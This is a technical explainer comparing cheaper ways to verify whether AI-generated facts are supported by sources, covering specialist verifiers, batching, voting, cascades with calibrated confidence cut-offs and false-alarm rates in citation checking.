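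In the PwC citation test, Claude Opus 4.6 cost 49 times as much per decision as GPT-OSS-120B at June 2026 prices. Price was a poor predictor of agreement with the reference labels in the test.

### Small specialist verifiers

A small model trained only to check whether a text supports a claim can run on a single rented GPU. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) trained such models on synthetic examples because people had labelled too few real errors to train on. Their best model has 770 million parameters, about a ninth the size of the MiniCheck version that Seo and colleagues tested.

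The first of their two methods starts from a claim that a person wrote and builds a document around it:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For "Marie Curie began teaching at the Sorbonne in 1906", they could be "Curie took over her husband's post at the Sorbonne in the year he died" and "Pierre Curie died in 1906".
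3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all the sentences. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes the document again with one sentence missing. If the remaining material no longer implies the fact, the new document becomes an example of missing support.
5. A program pairs the documents with shorter claims made from some of the facts. The document without Pierre's death still supports a claim that leaves out the year.

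The same claim therefore appears with different labels, depending on one sentence in the document. A model can't learn the labels from the claim's wording alone and has to look for the evidence.

The second method starts from real documents, which are closer to what a verifier reads in practice. GPT-4 summarises a passage from the document in one sentence. A program then deletes the passage's sentences one at a time and records which facts in the summary are no longer supported. Together, the two methods produced 14,000 examples, and Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset.

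They tested the model on ten datasets with human labels. The last column applies each verifier's cost per check to 300,000 verdicts.

| Verifier | Average balanced accuracy | Cost of 13,000 checks | Cost of 300,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 74.7% | $0.24 | about $6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.6% | $4.75 | about $110 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1% | $165 | about $3,800 |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | $107 | about $2,500 |

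MiniCheck's average score nearly matched GPT-4's at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. Those are 2024 prices, and the saving over a cheap current model is probably much smaller. Which model scored higher also depended on the material. GPT-4 led by 8 points on Wikipedia claims with citations (80.4% against 72.2%), while MiniCheck led by 7 on answers from search engines.

The training examples evidently mattered more than model size. An 11-billion-parameter model trained on 1.7 million ordinary entailment examples averaged only 61.0%. When Tang and colleagues further trained an older specialist model on their 14,000 synthetic examples, its average rose from 70.4% to 72.7%.

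*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared verifiers on about 3,000 of the human-labelled atomic biography facts from the FActScore project.

| Verifier | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.840 | 84.3% |
| MiniCheck | 0.827 | 83.1% |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion parameters | 0.802 | 80.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.740 | 75.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.731 | 75.4% |
| "True" for every fact | 0.364 | 57.4% |

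GPT-4o was 1.2 points more accurate than MiniCheck, a lead of about 36 facts. The formula for paired comparisons implies that a test of this size could reliably detect that lead only if the two verifiers disagreed on less than about 6% of the facts. They probably disagreed on more, since each was wrong on about 16%. A team checking biographies against Wikipedia would lose little accuracy by choosing MiniCheck over GPT-4o.

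However, MiniCheck fell far behind o1 on the ClearFacts claims that need several steps of inference. ClearCheck, the small Llama model that Seo and colleagues trained on multi-step examples, narrows the gap. MiniCheck also gives no reasons for its verdicts, and its developers trained it only on English text.

### One model call for a whole answer

A pipeline can also save money by combining steps. VERISCORE, by Song and colleagues, takes around 100 seconds and about 60 separate calls to check a 14-sentence answer: 14 to extract claims, 23 to search the web and 23 to verify the claims.

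*VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama to extract and verify claims in a single pass. A program first searches the web using each sentence of the answer as a query and combines the results, which average about 4,000 tokens. The model then reads the answer with these results and lists the claims, each with a verdict. The training labels came from VERISCORE.

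The researchers report that the new system is 6.6 times as fast as the old pipeline, but their average times, 23 seconds and 104 seconds, give a ratio of 4.5. The higher figure may be an average of the ratios for individual answers. Searching by sentence also cut search fees by 39%.

The two systems' scores had a correlation of 0.80 for single answers and 0.94 when averaged for each language model. But both figures measure agreement with VERISCORE, whose mistakes the new model has learned to copy, and not with people. Rajendhran and colleagues also reviewed 401 claims by hand and found none that the model had invented, although it had missed claims in 29% of the answers.

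The new system agrees with VERISCORE less closely on individual verdicts than on scores. It reproduced 66% of VERISCORE's claims with the same verdict and 18% with a different one, and it missed 15%. It is therefore better suited to ranking language models or tracking one over time than to deciding which facts to delete. Prompting an ordinary model to do the combined task works poorly. GPT-4o, given three examples, had a correlation with VERISCORE of only 0.33 and found no claims in about 29% of the answers.

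### Whole sentences and several facts per call

Checking whole sentences instead of individual facts takes a half to a quarter as many verdicts, since a sentence in the MiniCheck datasets usually contains two to four facts. Tang and colleagues compared this with splitting each sentence into facts and counting it as supported only if the verifier accepted every fact. Splitting raised GPT-4's average score from 75.3% to 75.6% and doubled its cost, while MiniCheck's average score fell from 74.7% to 73.3%.

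Splitting a sentence into facts can lower accuracy because one wrong rejection is enough to fail the whole sentence. If a verifier accepts 95% of supported facts and its errors are independent, it accepts only 81% of supported sentences with four facts. But a verdict on a whole sentence doesn't show which part lacks support, and it can't be used to calculate a score that counts facts.

A compromise is to check whole sentences first and split only the rejected ones into facts. With three facts per sentence, the 300,000 facts come from 100,000 sentences. If the verifier rejects 20% of these, or 20,000 sentences, checking the 60,000 facts in them brings the total to 160,000 verdicts. This method misses errors in sentences that the verifier wrongly accepts.

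When several facts share a source, a verifier can also judge them in one call. With the token counts above, judging four facts per call takes about 340 tokens per fact instead of 1,200, a saving of 72%. Most of the saving disappears if a search has found different passages for each fact.

The best recent evidence on how much this reduces accuracy comes from a related task. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had judge models decide whether an AI agent's output met a single written requirement. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 such decisions with human labels. The outputs are research reports, averaging 7,100 tokens, and records of coding work, averaging 49,400. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in points, when judges decided on several requirements at once.

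| Judge | Reports, two per call | Reports, four per call | Coding records, two per call | Coding records, four per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −1.7 | −1.1 | −20.0 | −31.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.6 | −1.9 | −8.9 | −26.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | +0.3 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −23.0 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.9 | −15.7 |

On reports the loss was small, though these four judges lost between 2.6 and 6.5 points with three requirements per call, more than with four. Such reversals suggest that chance had a considerable effect on the scores. The experiment used a fifth of the benchmark, and that subset contains only about 29 unmet requirements for the coding records, so a single changed verdict can move the score by nearly two points. The losses on coding records with four requirements per call are too large to be explained by chance.

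The results suggest that checking facts against a source in batches is reasonable when the source is a few pages long, but risky when the evidence is scattered over a very long text. Before relying on batching to save money, a team should use its own labelled facts to compare batched verdicts with verdicts from checking one fact at a time.

Long texts also widened the gap between small and large models. Qwen3.5-9B scored 6.6 points below the best judge on reports (88.1) and 17.8 points below the best judge on coding records (71.6).

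### Repeated votes and prompt wording

Asking a cheap model several times and taking the majority verdict raises the cost in proportion to the number of votes. It helps only on facts that the model usually gets right. If the model gives the right verdict with probability $p$ each time, a majority of three is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If a model judges a fact correctly with probability $p$ on each independent run, the majority verdict of three runs is correct with probability 0.78 when $p = 0.7$ and 0.22 when $p = 0.3$. Voting therefore makes a model's verdicts more consistent, whether they are right or wrong.

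In RuVerBench, no judge gained more than 1.2 points on reports, even with nine votes. On coding records, three votes added between 0.4 and 3.3 points, and further votes changed little. GPT-OSS-120B lost 3.6 points with nine votes. It was usually wrong on about a fifth of the requirements, and repeated voting replaced its occasional right answers on these with wrong ones.

Money for a second check is probably better spent on a model from another developer than on a second vote from the same model. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on reports and 21% on coding records. A shared error is therefore less likely when two such models agree, and their disagreements show which facts a person should check.

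Peng and colleagues also conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to the wording of the prompt. On coding records, a stricter prompt raised the scores of the two weakest of the six judges, GPT-OSS-120B by 8.5 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8, but lowered the score of the strongest, Kimi K2.6, by 9.2. On reports there was no clear pattern. These results support only the conclusion that a prompt that suits one model can harm another, as the FACTS Grounding tests also showed. A team that switches to a cheaper verifier should therefore test several prompts again.

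### Sending only the uncertain facts to a stronger model

In a *cascade*, a cheap verifier handles every fact and passes the uncertain ones to a stronger model or a person. If the cheap verifier costs 1 unit per fact, the strong one costs 49, and the cascade passes on a share $f$ of the facts, the average cost per fact is

$$1 + 49f$$

With 10% passed on, this is 5.9 units instead of 49. The savings depend on having a good measure of the cheap verifier's confidence.

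Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, describe a cascade for answering exam questions, with a small model, a large model and a human expert. One of their measures of confidence asks a model whether an answer is correct and compares the probabilities it assigns to the two possible replies:

$$\text{raw confidence} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

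A verifier that answers "supported" or "not supported" provides such a number without an extra call. The raw values tend to cluster near the extremes, so a model's confidence may be 99% when it is right far less often. Fanconi and van der Schaar correct this with a curve, fitted on 100 questions with known answers, that converts raw confidence into the chance of being right.

They choose the cut-off by adding up the costs of wrong answers, computation and referrals to the expert. For two verifiers, the same reasoning gives a simple rule. Let $c$ be the calibrated chance that the cheap verdict is right, $s$ the chance that the strong one would be, $L$ the cost of a wrong verdict and $k$ the cost of a strong call. Passing the fact on is worthwhile when

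$$(s - c)\,L > k$$

If $s$ is 0.95, $k$ is 49 units and a wrong verdict costs 1,000 units, the cascade should pass facts with a confidence below about 0.90 to the strong model. If a wrong verdict costs 10,000 units, the cut-off rises only to about 0.945, because the strong model is wrong 5% of the time.

If false acceptances matter most, a team can use human-labelled facts to set a confidence cut-off for the cheap verifier. It runs the verifier on these facts, sorts the accepted ones by confidence, and picks the lowest cut-off that keeps the share of unsupported facts above it acceptably small. It then checks the cut-off on newly labelled facts. Even if people find no errors in 300 confidently accepted facts, the true error rate among such facts could still be about 1%.

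### Confident errors

A cascade can't correct an error that the cheap verifier makes with high confidence. Suppose 200 of 1,000 facts are unsupported and the cheap verifier accepts 40 of them. It sends the 100 facts it is least confident about to the strong verifier, including 15 of those 40. The other 25 remain accepted, so the false acceptance rate would be 12.5% even if the strong verifier were perfect.

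In *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, Hajihashemi and Shen (2026) tested two small verifiers that both scored wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems at 0.83 to 0.84 out of 1 on average. A confidence cut-off could hardly separate wrong answers from right ones.

The OMVV method chooses between the two verifiers for each answer. It accepts answers that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one and sends the rest to an expensive judge. It also sends the judge a random sample of the answers it accepted or rejected, and uses the results to adjust the thresholds. With a target false acceptance rate of 20%, the upper threshold rises by 0.8 of a step when the judge finds a wrong answer above it, and falls by 0.2 of a step when the judge finds a wrong answer below it. These movements balance when the method accepts 20% of wrong answers.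 Results from the random sample are given more weight because each represents many unsampled verdicts.

The table compares the false acceptance rate of this method with that of cascades using one of the small verifiers. The last column gives OMVV's cost as a share of the cost of sending every answer to the judge.

| Task | 1.5-billion verifier | 3-billion verifier | OMVV | OMVV's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
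| Mathematics (MATH) | 76.6% | 58.5% | 16.5% | 31% |
| Logic puzzles | 55.6% | 83.6% | 18.4% | 37% |
| General knowledge | 40.3% | 32.5% | 19.9% | 28% |
| Algebra | 48.1% | 25.6% | 13.8% | 26% |

OMVV stayed within its target on every task, and neither single verifier did so on any. This is only partly due to choosing between verifiers, because OMVV also considers how many of the other answers to the same question agree with the one it is judging. The test covers whole answers rather than facts with a source, and GPT-4o was the judge on two of the tasks, so its errors counted as correct. A budget of about 30% still left one wrong answer in five or six undetected.

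The random sample is easy to copy and costs little. In the cascade that costs 5.9 units per fact, sending a random 2% of the confident verdicts to the strong model adds about 0.9 units per fact. For 300,000 facts, that is 5,400 extra checks, enough to show whether the cheap model is often wrong when it is confident. People should label some of the sample too, since the strong model may share the cheap model's mistakes.

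### False alarms when errors are rare

A cheap verifier becomes expensive if people have to review many false alarms. Let $u$ be the share of facts that are unsupported, $a$ the false acceptance rate and $r$ the false rejection rate. The share of rejections that are right is

$$\frac{u(1-a)}{u(1-a) + (1-u)r}$$

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) applied this calculation to programs that look for invented citations in scientific papers. Its benchmark contains 2,526 bibliography entries, some genuine and some that have false details or cite papers that don't exist. The models in the first three rows below judged each entry from memory in a single call. The last column applies the formula to a collection in which 2% of the entries are false, the rate the researchers consider realistic.

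| Verifier | False entries flagged | Genuine entries flagged | Flags that are right at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with an optional lookup tool | 99.0% | 43.1% | 4% |
| Lookup tool first, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

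Most flags would be false alarms with every set-up in the table. If a verifier with Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rates checked 300,000 facts, of which 2% were unsupported, it would correctly flag about 5,500 facts and wrongly flag about 47,000. Having people review all these flags at Min and colleagues' rate would cost about $7,000, more than the model calls in most of the examples above. For half the flags to be right, the false rejection rate would have to be below 2%.

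A model acting as an agent with database search makes up to five extra lookups per entry. With search, GPT-5.1 found more of the false entries but also flagged more of the genuine ones, so the share of its flags that were correct stayed at 4%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, that share fell by more than half. The agents tended to flag an entry as soon as one database had no record of it, though each database lacks many real papers. An agent that searches for evidence on atomic facts could make the same mistake, so one failed search should lead to another search or human review rather than immediate rejection.

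The last row shows the same lookup tool and model as the row above, but used in a fixed order. The tool, a rule-based program, checks every entry first, and the model receives only those the tool cannot settle. This cut false alarms from 43.1% to 3.7%, and the rate was 5.8% on a second set of entries. The researchers developed the tool alongside the benchmark, so they treat the result as an upper bound. It still suggests that cheap, exact checks, such as comparing dates or names with a record, should come before any model.

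These error rates do not transfer directly to support checks, because a verifier that is given a source doesn't have to rely on memory. The rates can also change without notice. Kim and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 through the same kind of online service in May and September 2026, and the share of genuine entries it flagged rose from 7.2% to 15.4%. A cut-off that works when it is chosen may therefore produce twice as many false alarms a few months later.

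### Choosing a set-up

The type of check determines which verifiers are worth testing. If one short passage settles each fact, a specialist such as MiniCheck or a cheap general model is a sensible first choice. If verdicts need calculation or evidence from several documents, a strong model is a better first choice. If a verdict depends on earlier conversation, a strong model can rewrite the fact so that a cheaper one can check it against the source, but checking for contradictions between turns needs a strong model for the whole check.

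How much effort to spend on cutting costs depends on the number of facts. At the token counts above, a model that costs $5 per million tokens checks 10,000 facts for $60, which is less than the cost of building and testing a cascade. For hundreds of thousands of facts, or a check that runs every day, it is worth labelling several hundred facts to compare cheaper set-ups.

| Use of the verdicts | Up to about 10,000 facts | Hundreds of thousands of facts |
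|---|---|---|
| Comparing systems or reporting a score | One general model for every fact | A specialist or one-pass verifier, with a human sample to correct the score |
| Flagging facts for an editor | A strong model, one fact per call | A cascade whose cut-off keeps the number of flags within what editors can review |
| Preventing harm from unsupported facts | Two strong models from different developers, and a person where they disagree | A cascade that accepts only very confident verdicts, with random checks of accepted facts by people |

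For the uses in the last row, the labelled set needs extra unsupported facts. If the cheap verifier still confidently accepts too many unsupported facts, the cascade should send more facts to the next verifier, even if that removes most of the saving.
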